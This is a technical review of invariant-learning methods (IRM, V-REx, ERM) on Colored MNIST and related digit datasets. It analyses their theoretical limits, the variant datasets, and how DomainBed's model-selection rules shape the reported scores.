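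Aligning features without regard to class works poorly when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose class 1 makes up half of one domain and 90% of another. A classifier that is perfect in the first domain and has aligned features must predict class 1 for half of the images in the second. At best, it is right about all of those images and about the 10% that are not in class 1, so its accuracy there cannot exceed 60%. Arjovsky and colleagues give this example with a limit of 20%, which is too low.

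### The original scores on Colored MNIST

The table shows mean accuracies from the papers that introduced IRM and REx. "Preferred rule" is the result of the checks above, assuming a sufficiently strong penalty for methods that use one.

| Method | Preferred rule | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Colour | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | Colour | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | Shape | 72.4% | 66.1% |
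| IRM | Shape | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | Shape | 71.5% | 68.7% |

The simple checks predict which side each method ends up on. Group DRO's five-point advantage over ERM is not good evidence that it relies less on colour. A training accuracy above 85% indicates memorised noise, which alone can raise the test score.

IRM scored lower at test than the greyscale network, which misread about 4% of the digits. A network that followed colour on about 5% of the images and misread about 10% of the digits in the rest would get both of IRM's scores. On this estimate, IRM removed most of the reliance on colour but learned the shapes less well than the greyscale network did.

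According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), the original study chose IRM's hyperparameters using test accuracy and ERM's arbitrarily, which made the comparison uneven. The REx experiments reused IRM's settings, so they also benefited from the test data. The scores show that these objectives can lead a network to ignore colour, but not that someone without access to the test domain would find the right settings. In the DomainBed comparison, where models were selected using training-domain data, IRM and V-REx had no clear advantage over ERM.

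Results are sensitive to when the penalty takes effect. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* found that increasing it sharply after about 100 passes through the data worked best. If the penalty is strong from the start, the network learns to satisfy it by giving every image the same output. If the penalty is increased too late, the network has already memorised the training images. All the losses are then close to zero, so their variance and IRMv1's gradients are too, even though the network still uses colour. Plain ERM eventually drives both penalties down in this way. The paper suggests increasing the penalty when accuracy on held-out training-domain images starts to fall behind training accuracy, but tested this only on Colored MNIST.

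### How many domains are enough?

A serious objection to IRM is that it can fail when there are too few training domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied data in which the label determines the means of two groups of Gaussian features. The invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every domain, whereas the distribution of the $d_e$ spurious features varies. The observed input is a linear mixture of all these features. With unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if the number of domains exceeds $d_e$. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, it relies on spurious features, and some predictor based on those features alone has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

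An example with two spurious features and two training domains shows why. Let both features have variance 1, with means $(2y,\,y)$ in one domain and $(y,\,2y)$ in the other. Each feature's relationship to the label differs between the domains, but their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both. The sum therefore looks invariant, and its sign gives the right label 98% of the time. In a new domain with means $(-2y,\,-y)$, it gives the wrong label 98% of the time. V-REx would not penalise a classifier based on the sum either, because its risk is the same in both training domains, and Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to REx and similar methods. A third training domain with means $(2y,\,2y)$ would show that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there would be $4y$.

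Colored MNIST has a single spurious feature and two training domains, so it easily meets this requirement. A set of photographs could have hundreds of spurious features and only three or four domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their theorem for linear models requires a number of domains that grows with the number of input dimensions, and they call it pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues give some theoretical support for the idea that two can be enough. In a simplified Colored MNIST, where the input is one bit for shape and one for colour, any two different flip rates identify all the predictors that are invariant at every flip rate. They also prove that almost any two domains are enough for the exact version of IRM when the set of inputs is finite and the probabilities vary smoothly enough (as analytic functions)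 with the parameters that distinguish the domains.

These results are compatible with the objection. A finite set of inputs has only finitely many possible groupings, and every grouping that is not truly invariant will almost surely differ between two randomly chosen domains. With continuous features, a model can adjust how much of each it uses until the mixture looks the same in both domains, and images are closer to this case.

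Ahuja and colleagues supply a guarantee for finite samples. Their Proposition 5 uses the linear setting in which they proved that ERM keeps relying on spurious features. If the number of training examples exceeds

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every solution of a version of IRM with slack $\epsilon/2$ in its constraint lies within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the desired predictor. Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a finite class of linear models and $L'$ bounds the gradient of the loss, as in Proposition 4. Halving the distance to the right answer takes sixteen times as much data, but IRM does get there, whereas ERM does not.

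The proposition requires a model class that contains the desired predictor and excludes models with weights close to zero, which would satisfy the constraint trivially. It also requires sufficiently varied domains, at least as many as there are input dimensions. The networks in the original Colored MNIST experiment took 14-by-14 images with two colour channels, or 392 numbers. A linear model of the same input would need at least 392 domains, and the number required for polynomial models of degree $p$ grows like the $p$-th power of the dimension. The proposition shows that IRM can succeed where ERM cannot, but it does not explain IRM's success with two domains.

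### What the practical penalty misses

The IRMv1 penalty is weaker than IRM's constraint. It measures only whether scaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss, so overconfidence on some images can cancel out underconfidence on others. Kamath and colleagues found that this can make IRMv1 rely on colour more than ERM does.

Their example has label noise of 0.1 and colour-flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. Shape is the better feature in both domains. The table shows the best predictors under squared loss with unlimited data. The outputs are for the class indicated by shape, on a scale from −1 to 1.

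| Method | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour conflicts | Loss, flip rate 0.2 | Loss, flip rate 0.25 | Loss, flip rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

In the domain with flip rate 0.2, the correct average labels are 0.946 when the features agree and 0.385 when they conflict. IRMv1's outputs are slightly too high when the features agree, which is common, and much too low when they conflict, which is rare. The two errors cancel in the gradient, as they also do at a flip rate of 0.25. Adding training domains with flip rates below 0.28 does not change the solution.

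All three predictors give the same labels and are right 90% of the time in every domain, so the failure affects the loss but not the accuracy. V-REx is less vulnerable to this failure because the IRMv1 solution has different risks in the two training domains. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 600, the exact IRM solution has a lower V-REx objective than the IRMv1 solution.

With the usual Colored MNIST rates, the IRMv1 penalty selects shape, and networks trained with it clearly beat ERM networks in Kamath and colleagues' experiments with 100 random hyperparameter settings. In the problem case, the two methods performed about equally, so the networks did not fail as badly as the theory predicts. The weakness was more visible in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

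Sampling noise causes another difficulty. No feature has exactly the same relationship with the label in two finite samples, so enforcing the constraint exactly can leave only the predictor that always outputs zero. Kamath and colleagues showed this by changing the noise and flip rates of three domains by at most 0.005. The penalty weight therefore has to suit the sample size, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

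### Invariance that holds only in the training domains

A predictor that satisfies the constraint on the training domains may not satisfy it on others. For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly match the best invariant predictor on the training distribution and be nearly optimal for the penalised objective, but still behave like ERM on almost all inputs from a sufficiently distant domain. If the spurious correlations reverse in that domain, the predictor's accuracy there is close to zero.

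The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the result depends on domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation treat each domain as a special case. In Colored MNIST, every combination of shape class and colour occurs in all three domains, so a model cannot use one rule for the training combinations and another for the test ones. The objection applies more strongly to photographs from a new place, which may look unlike any training image.

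Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured the problem in trained networks. They fitted a linear classifier to the networks' features to see whether it could identify the domain. They also divided the error on new domains into four parts:

- errors already present in the training domains;
- errors that remain even if a new linear classifier is fitted to the features in the new domains;
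- the further errors of a single linear classifier fitted to all the domains together;
- the further errors of the classifier that the network actually learned.

The experiments used a different dataset, also called Colored MNIST, in which each of the five domains pairs digits with its own randomly chosen colours. All the methods, including ERM, produced features that did not reveal which training domain an image came from. The unseen domains usually remained easy to distinguish, and the error on them was mostly above 80%. The features still separated the digits within each domain, so most of the error came from the last two parts.

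The exception was a penalty on statistical dependence between features and domain. At the right strength, it made the features invariant in the unseen domains too, and the error there fell to 9%, the same as in training. Alignment can therefore work, but success on the training domains does not show that it has worked on unseen ones. On tissue images from several hospitals, Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between how invariant the features were across training and unseen domains and the error on the unseen domains.

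They also prove that a model that makes no errors in training will make none in a new domain if its features have the same distribution within each class in all domains, including the new one. But no training method can check whether the feature distributions match in the new domain.

### Pure covariate shift, and methods for both shifts

Under pure covariate shift, IRM has no advantage over ERM, because the unaltered input already satisfies IRM's constraint. If the model class is too simple, the constraint can be harmful. For $y=x^2$, the best straight line on $[0,1]$ differs from the best one on $[1,2]$, so the constraint would rule out $x$ even though $x$ determines $y$ exactly. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a similar example and recommend that, when the model has little capacity, the penalty be reduced, which brings IRM closer to ERM.

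*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), a commentary on domain generalisation, describes IRM differently, as an example of methods whose design suits covariate shift. This is hard to reconcile with Ahuja and colleagues' results on covariate shift. The commentary argues more persuasively that real shifts usually combine changes in $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$, while common benchmarks mostly test changes in $P(X)$.

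REx was an early attempt to handle both kinds of shift at once. Like Group DRO, it gives more weight to domains where a limited model does badly, and in the straight-line example with unequal domains it would reach the same solution, with an error of 0.089 in each domain. It can also train a model to ignore colour, which Group DRO cannot do. In the REx paper, V-REx outperformed IRM on coloured digits with added covariate shift.

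More recent work also tries to handle both kinds of shift. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) addresses domains that differ in both their marginal and conditional distributions. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* claims to handle correlation and diversity shift with a single method that aligns the gradients from different domains.

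Whether gradient matching rejects colour depends on whether it compares only the directions of the gradients or also their sizes. For a linear model of shape and colour with squared loss and weights starting at zero, the first step on Colored MNIST would increase the shape weight in proportion to 0.5 in both domains, and the colour weight in proportion to 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. The directions agree for both features but the sizes agree only for shape, so a method that compares only directions has no basis for preferring shape. The 2025 method's reported results do not show how well it would do on an unknown domain, because they come from models selected using validation data from the test domain.

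## Digit datasets that isolate one cause of failure

On Colored MNIST, the colour reversal changes $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ together, and a quarter of the labels are noisy, so a low score has several possible explanations. Researchers have since built variants that change fewer things at once. They all use the same handwritten digits, so it is easier to trace a difference in score to a difference in how the datasets were built.

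### Rotated MNIST

In Rotated MNIST the inputs change and there is no spurious feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz build it as follows:

1. Pool MNIST's 70,000 images and divide them evenly among six domains.
2. Rotate each domain's images by its own angle: 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°.
3. Keep the ten digits as classes, with their original labels.
4. Train on five angles and test on the sixth.

Random guessing scores 10%, and the best achievable score is close to 100%. Older versions of the dataset rotated the same 1,000 digits to every angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider that a leak of test data, because each test image is a rotated copy of a training image. They also rule out training on artificially rotated digits, because that would expose the model to the kind of shift being tested.

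The table shows ERM's accuracy in their experiments and in a later set of results from *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024).

| Held-out angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2020 | 95.6% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| ERM, 2024 | 95.3% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

The four middle angles have training angles on both sides, and ERM makes about 1% errors there. At 0° and 75° it has to extrapolate by 15°, and its error rate is three to four times as high. Only these two of the six angles are much of a test, and they have little effect on the mean, which would rise by just one point if a method reached 99% at both. In the 2020 comparison, aligning features with MMD scored 96.6% at 0°, one point above ERM, but scored half a point below ERM at 75°. These differences barely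 show in the means, which were between 97.9% and 98.1% for all nine methods and are often read as a tie. A method passes on this dataset if it scores about 99% at both end angles.

Larger rotations are much harder. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (2023) treats nine angles as a sequence and varies the step between them. ERM's accuracy is 90.2% with 10° steps, 85.5% with 15°, 75.8% with 20° and 62.0% with 30°. But nine domains at 20° steps span 160°, and a 6 turned that far looks a lot like a 9. Some of the drop in accuracy at the larger steps may therefore come from images whose correct label depends on the domain, which is no longer covariate shift.

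### Four ways to link colour and label

Ahuja and colleagues keep the two classes and the colour reversal of Colored MNIST and vary the reason why colour goes with the label. Let $S$ be the class that the digit's shape indicates, and let $\oplus$ mean "exactly one of the two is 1", so that adding a noise bit of 1 flips a value. Three of their datasets come from one pair of equations:

$$Y=S\oplus N,\qquad C=\begin{cases}Y\oplus F&\text{with probability }\theta\\ N\oplus F&\text{with probability }1-\theta\end{cases}$$

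The label noise $N$ is 1 with probability 0.25, and the colour noise $F$ is 1 with probability $p$, the usual colour-flip rate.

- AC-CMNIST ("anti-causal") has $\theta=1$. The colour is an effect of the label, as in the original Colored MNIST.
- CF-CMNIST ("confounded") has $\theta=0$. The noise $N$ affects both label and colour, so it is their common cause.
- HB-CMNIST ("hybrid") has $\theta=0.8$ and mixes the two.

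The fourth dataset, CS-CMNIST ("covariate shift"), has no label noise and creates the link by selection. Give each digit a random colour, keep the image with probability $1-p$ if colour and class match and with probability $p$ if they do not, and set $Y=S$. On average the filter discards half of the images. Among those it keeps,

$$P(C=1\mid Y=1)=\frac{\tfrac12(1-p)}{\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\,p}=1-p$$

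which is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three domains, exactly as in AC-CMNIST. Yet a digit with the shape of class 1 has label 1 in either colour and in every domain, so $P(Y\mid X)$ never changes. The same visible reversal of colours is thus a covariate shift in CS-CMNIST, while in AC-CMNIST it also involves a concept shift.

The next table lists three probabilities for each dataset, the first two for training and the third for test. They follow from the equations if the two classes are equally common, which is very nearly true of MNIST.

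| Dataset | $P(C=1\mid Y=1)$ | $P(Y=1\mid C=1)$ | $P(Y=1\mid S=1,\,C=0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| AC-CMNIST | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.43, 0.96 |
| CF-CMNIST | 0.30, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.25 |
| HB-CMNIST | 0.78, 0.71, 0.22 | 0.85, 0.76, 0.20 | 0.51, 0.59, 0.90 |

CF-CMNIST is unlike the other datasets. Colour alone does not predict the label in any domain, because $P(C\mid Y=0)$ and $P(C\mid Y=1)$ are equal within each domain. Ahuja and colleagues describe the colour as spuriously correlated with the label because $P(C\mid Y=1)$ differs so much between domains, but that difference only reflects how common each colour is. Colour does predict whether the noise has flipped the label, which helps only a model that also recognises the digit. The best rule for the training data is to follow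 the shape when $C=0$ and predict the opposite class when $C=1$. That rule is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

CS-CMNIST has a correlation shift but no concept shift, CF-CMNIST has a concept shift but no correlation shift, and AC-CMNIST has both. CF-CMNIST is the wrong dataset for testing whether a method drops a feature that predicts the label by itself.

The covariate shift in CS-CMNIST also depends on exact labels. Ahuja and colleagues note that $P(Y\mid X)$ is relatively stable if labelling is nearly deterministic, but under their formula even slight ambiguity can make it vary considerably between domains. Suppose annotators would assign class 1 to a certain handwritten digit 95% of the time, and the filter compares the colour with the assigned label. When this digit appears in the colour of class 0, the probability that its label is 1 is 0.68, 0.83 and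 0.99 in the three domains. With 1% ambiguity instead of 5%, the probability ranges from 0.92 to almost 1.

### ERM and IRM on the four datasets

Ahuja and colleagues ran their sample-size experiment on all four datasets with fully connected networks. Each cell below gives the mean test error of ERM, then of IRM. The last two rows give theoretical errors for comparison.

| Training images | CS-CMNIST | CF-CMNIST | AC-CMNIST | HB-CMNIST |
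|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% / 43% | 65% / 66% | 78% / 77% | 65% / 67% |
| 5,000 | 24% / 29% | 68% / 68% | 75% / 75% | 63% / 61% |
| 10,000 | 16% / 15% | 67% / 59% | 75% / 60% | 62% / 51% |
| 30,000 | 10% / 11% | 67% / 47% | 70% / 50% | 60% / 35% |
| 60,000 | 8% / 10% | 68% / 45% | 72% / 33% | 60% / 33% |
| Best rule for the training data | 0% | 90% | 90% | 57.5% |
| Shape only | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

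On CS-CMNIST, whether ERM or IRM is more accurate varies with the sample size. Similar accuracies could mean that both methods ignore colour or that neither does. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) provides a comparison that helps distinguish these cases. It removes the label noise from Colored MNIST, which gives the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label as CS-CMNIST, although colour is an effect of the label. ERM's accuracy was 92.7% and IRM's was 91.0%, close to the results of Ahuja and colleagues, while a network trained on greyscale copies, which cannot use colour, reached 97.9%.

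Both methods therefore still use colour. With two classes, every mistake on an image where shape and colour conflict is a prediction of the class that colour suggests. Such images make up 90% of the test domain, so ERM's 8% error means that it predicts that class on about 9% of them. At 1,000 images, it does so on about half. ERM is approaching the correct solution on this dataset but has not reached it.

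On the three noisy datasets, IRM pulls ahead only with about 10,000 images or more. The training schedule may partly explain why it needs so many. IRM ran for 1,000 steps with batches of 512 images, and its penalty was strengthened after step 190. With 60,000 images, this happens during the second pass through the data. With 1,000 images, it happens after almost 100 passes, when memorisation may already have weakened the penalty. Comparing methods on small samples with a fixed number of steps therefore tests the schedule as well as the method.

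ERM's error is 12 points lower on HB-CMNIST than on AC-CMNIST, but the equations suggest that this is not because it generalises better. For the digits 0–4, $S=0$ and the label equals $N$, so both formulas for the colour agree. For 5–9 they give opposite colours, which makes colour too unreliable to outweigh shape. The best rule for the training data therefore uses colour to classify the digits 0–4 and predicts class 1 for 5–9. Its test error is 57.5%, close to ERM's 59.7%.

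IRM does worst on CF-CMNIST, where its error of 45% is only a little better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that correlations created by a common cause are harder to remove and may need more data. I doubt that the common cause itself is the obstacle. Substituting $Y=S\oplus N$ into the formula for AC-CMNIST gives

$$C_{\text{AC}}=S\oplus(N\oplus F)=S\oplus C_{\text{CF}}$$

so anyone who can read the digits can convert one dataset into the other by recolouring it. As functions of shape and colour, the predictors available to IRM have the same risks and satisfy the same constraints in both. The difference must come from the network and its training. In CF-CMNIST a network has to combine colour with shape before colour is of any use, and IRM may find that combination harder to undo.

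ERM has an error of 68% on CF-CMNIST. A rule based on colour alone would have an error of 50%, and one based on shape alone 25%, so the network must have learned the combination of colour and shape. ERM can therefore fail badly even without an easy shortcut.

### A ten-class version of the covariate-shift set

*Joint Covariate-Alignment and Concept-Alignment* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) used CS-CMNIST with ten digits, ten colours and 20,000 images per domain. ERM reached 60.3% and IRM 62.5%. A penalty that extends IRM reached 86.1% alone and 90.7%, the best result, when combined with MMD alignment. All scores are from models selected on training-domain data.

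Nguyen and colleagues set each label equal to the digit, so $P(Y\mid X)$ does not change, and only the link between colour and label does. They attribute the gain to the dataset having both covariate and concept shift, but this dataset has no concept shift. Their result is more useful as evidence that ERM can be 30 points behind another method under pure covariate shift at a realistic sample size.

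The paper's formula keeps matching colour-digit pairs with probability $1-p$, but the accompanying explanation gives the probability as $p$. With ten colours, a random colour matches the digit only a tenth of the time, so a filter that keeps matches with probability 0.9 and mismatches with probability 0.1 produces a training domain in which colour and digit match in 50% of images, not 90%. In the other two domains the figures are 31% and 1%. It is safer to rebuild the set by choosing the percentage of matches first and colouring the digits accordingly.

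### Adding an imbalance to the colour reversal

Real domains seldom differ only in one correlation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* keeps the colour reversal and the label noise of Colored MNIST and adds a second difference between the training domains, in three versions:

- Class imbalance varies the proportion $p$ of digits from 0 to 4. This changes $P(Y)$ as well.
- Digit imbalance drops 0 and 5 and varies the proportion $p$ of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7. Two of these belong to each class, so the classes stay balanced.
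- Colour imbalance uses two shades of red and two of green, each in its own input channel, and varies the proportion $p$ of the first shade within each colour.

This $p$ is not the colour-flip rate. Presumably one training domain uses $p$ and the other $1-p$, since there is no imbalance at $p=0.5$ and the two domains have no inputs in common at $p=0$. In each version, a rule based on shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

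V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between domains, clearly beat IRM on all three datasets. Both methods used the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRM on the original dataset, with three trials per point. To check whether the result was due to these settings, the paper then drew 340 random combinations of network width, learning rate, L2 penalty, training length, penalty weight and penalty start for each value of $p$. It counted the combinations that scored above 50% at test and higher in training than at test. The second condition excludes rules such as "not colour".

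| Dataset | $p$ | V-REx settings that succeeded | IRM settings that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% | none |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% | none |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% | none |

These numbers are small, given that the threshold for success was no higher than guessing. In the DomainBed comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings per method. Assuming the same search ranges, a search of that size would have a 33% chance of including at least one success on colour imbalance and a 59% chance on class imbalance. The ranking also depends on $p$. With milder imbalance, V-REx succeeded less often than IRM because it more often learned a degenerate rule.

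An imbalance can defeat IRM by letting a network treat the training domains differently. In the colour version at $p=0$, one training domain contains only the first shades of red and green, and the other contains only the second. A network can learn that the first shades predict the label correctly 80% of the time and the second 90%. A single classifier that relies entirely on colour is then optimal in both domains, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. In an imagined dialogue at the end of their paper, Ahuja and colleagues make the general point that IRM can help only if the domains overlap in the network's representation.

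V-REx still penalises the colour rule for having an error of 0.1 in one domain and 0.2 in the other. But if the network gives the opposite of colour's answer on an eighth of the images in the more reliable shades, its error is 0.2 in both domains, still below the 0.25 of a perfect shape rule. With a strong penalty, this solution would score better than either rule on the V-REx objective. The experiments show that training can avoid this solution, but the low success rates suggest that it does not do so reliably.

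### How different the training domains must be

Methods that compare domains need the domains to differ, and Choe and colleagues measured how large the difference must be. They fixed the average colour-flip rate at 0.2 and widened the gap between the rates in the two training domains. IRM outperformed ERM with any gap, and its test accuracy exceeded 50% once the gap reached 0.05. As the gap grew, IRM's accuracy approached the 70.6% achieved by a greyscale network.

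With squared loss, a predictor that multiplies the colour by the best pooled weight $c$ has IRMv1 gradients of $+cg$ and $-cg$ in the two domains, where $g$ is the gap. The penalty is the sum of their squares, $2c^2g^2$, so halving the gap divides it by four. A penalty weight that works on Colored MNIST may therefore be far too weak for two hospitals that differ only slightly.

Adding training domains did not make up for a narrow range of flip rates. With rates spread between 0.1 and 0.3, IRM scored 70.1% with two training domains, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten.

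In another series, Choe and colleagues made shape less stable by varying the label noise between training domains around an average of 0.25, while keeping the colour flip rates at 0.1 and 0.2. When the label noise differed by 0.05, IRM still reached 70.4% test accuracy. At a difference of 0.1, shape and colour are equally unstable, and IRM's accuracy was close to 50%. At larger differences, its accuracy fell towards ERM's because colour was now the more stable feature. IRM is designed to rely on the more stable feature, so a tester who forgot that real label noise varies between sites would have wrongly attributed these results to a flaw in the method.

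Their other changes give the following test accuracies. The five- and ten-class versions assign one colour to each class.

| Change to Colored MNIST | ERM | IRM | Greyscale network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Weaker colour link (training flip rates 0.45 and 0.35) | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Five classes | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| Ten classes | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |

With the weaker link between colour and label, shape predicts the label better than colour does, even in training, so a perfect learner would do well on the test set without a special training method. ERM still scored ten points below the greyscale network. ERM's training accuracy was 81.5%, above the 75% that a rule based on shape can reach, so it had memorised some of the noise.

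When there are more than two classes, results should be compared with the greyscale score rather than with random guessing. With ten classes, ERM's 39.2% is 33 points below the score of a network given only greyscale images, but it could look like partial success because it is almost four times the score of random guessing.

The same design also works for text. Choe and colleagues ended positive film-review sentences with a full stop and negative ones with an exclamation mark, using the noise and flip rates of Colored MNIST. When the link between punctuation and sentiment was reversed, ERM scored 30.4% and IRM 61.4%, compared with 61.5% for a model trained on unaltered sentences. Choe and colleagues chose the settings by the lowest accuracy across three test sets, one of which had the reversed link, so the result shows what IRM can achieve with the right settings but not how to find them.

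### Rotation and colour in one grid

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines the two basic tests, rotation and colour. Its Rotated-Colored MNIST pools the 70,000 digits, sorts them into two classes, flips a quarter of the labels, and gives each domain a rotation angle and a colour-flip rate. Whoever builds the dataset chooses the step between angles and between flip rates. A step of 0.1 between flip rates gives ten rates at every angle.

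The grid allows tests on a new angle with familiar flip rates, a new flip rate at familiar angles, or a new angle and a new flip rate together. If a method passes the first two tests and fails the third, neither shift alone explains the failure. The choice of training cells also matters, because if each angle came with only one flip rate, a network could learn how much to rely on colour at each angle. IRM can exploit the same loophole in the imbalanced datasets.

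### Which dataset answers which question

| Question about a method | Dataset | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cope with new-looking inputs when nothing is spurious? | Rotated MNIST, 0° and 75° only | About 99% accuracy at both angles |
| Does it drop colour when shape settles the label? | CS-CMNIST | An error near the greyscale network's 2% |
| Does it drop colour when colour is the better predictor in training? | AC-CMNIST | An error near 25%, and not well below it |
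| Does it drop colour when colour helps only in combination with shape? | CF-CMNIST | An error near 25% |
| Does it cope with a mixture of the two links? | HB-CMNIST | An error near 25%; ERM's 60% is already close to the best training rule's 57.5% |
| Does it still drop colour when the domains also contain different digits or shades? | Digit and colour imbalance | Accuracy near 75% over a broad range of settings |
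| How much must the training domains differ? | Colored MNIST with a varying gap between flip rates | Accuracy near the greyscale network's at small gaps |
| Does it tolerate a slightly unstable true feature? | Colored MNIST with label noise that varies by domain | Little loss while shape is more stable than colour |
| Can it handle a new angle and a new colour link together? | Rotated-Colored MNIST | Accuracy near 75% in cells where both are new |

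## Choosing the model and reading the score

Most training methods have settings, such as a penalty weight or a learning rate, so a tester normally trains several networks and scores only one. Model selection is the rule for choosing the settings and the checkpoint (the network saved at a particular point in training), including which data can be used to choose them. On Colored MNIST, changing the rule moves IRM's accuracy on the reversed domain from 10% to 65%.

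### Why validation on the training domains rewards colour

The usual procedure is to hold back some training images and keep the network that classifies them best. On Colored MNIST the held-back images have the same link between colour and label as the rest. Suppose each candidate network follows colour on a random fraction $q$ of images and reads the shape perfectly on the others. Its accuracies are

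$$\text{validation}=0.75+0.10\,q,\qquad \text{test}=0.75-0.65\,q$$

Each point gained in validation comes with a loss of 6.5 points at test, so the procedure picks the candidate that relies most on colour, whatever objective produced the candidates. IRM might ignore colour at one penalty weight and use it at a weaker one, and validation will then select the weaker one. In effect, the selection step is ERM over a short list of networks. Kamath and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited data, the ERM predictor has a squared loss of 0.985 on the reversed domain, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

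This can happen even when the colour link does not reverse. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) uses a variant in which colour intensity encodes the digit during training and all test digits are white. In this variant too, performance on the training distribution was negatively correlated with performance on the white digits.

### The three rules in DomainBed

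Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, the software they used for their comparison, with three rules for selecting a model. Each rule rests on a different assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

- Training-domain validation holds back 20% of each training domain, pools these images and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions.
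- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains a model for each training domain, leaving that domain out and scoring the model on it. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains with them on all the training domains. It assumes that training and test domains come from one distribution over domains, and that the aim is good average performance.
- Test-domain validation, or the "oracle", picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test domain. It assumes access to data that domain generalisation rules out.

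For each method and test domain, DomainBed draws 20 random settings. Oracle selection can use the test domain to check each setting only once, at the end of training, so it cannot choose an early checkpoint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark. Its scores can be too optimistic, because it uses test data, or too pessimistic, because it is limited to so few settings.

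They also argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

### Reading the Colored MNIST table

DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn. The table gives the test accuracy of ERM, IRM (which looks for features with a stable relation to the label) and MMD (which aligns the features of different domains).

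| Selection rule | Method | 0.1 held out | 0.2 held out | 0.9 held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| | MMD | 72.1% | 72.8% | 10.5% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| | MMD | 50.1% | 55.0% | 22.8% | 42.6% |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
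| | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| | MMD | 67.3% | 72.8% | 50.2% | 63.4% |

Under training-domain selection, the 52% average combines two easy tests with one failure, as the pooled colour-flip rates show. No method scored near 52% on any single domain, so the average does not mean the methods were guessing.

| Held-out rate | Training rates | Pooled rate | Colour rule in training | Shape rule in training | Test accuracy of the better rule |
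|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.55 | 45% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 85% | 75% | 10% |

When the training data include the reversed domain, the correlations between colour and label nearly cancel out and plain ERM learns shape. A perfect learner trained by ERM would average 53.3% over the three tests, so the published 52.0% is close to the best ERM could do.

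*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between domains, averages 52.1% under the same selection rule. It gives no scores for the individual domains, but if V-REx scored about 73% on both easy tests, as the other methods did, it scored about 10% on the hard one. The three methods have similar scores because the selection rule discards any network that ignores colour, so these scores are not evidence that their objectives work equally well.

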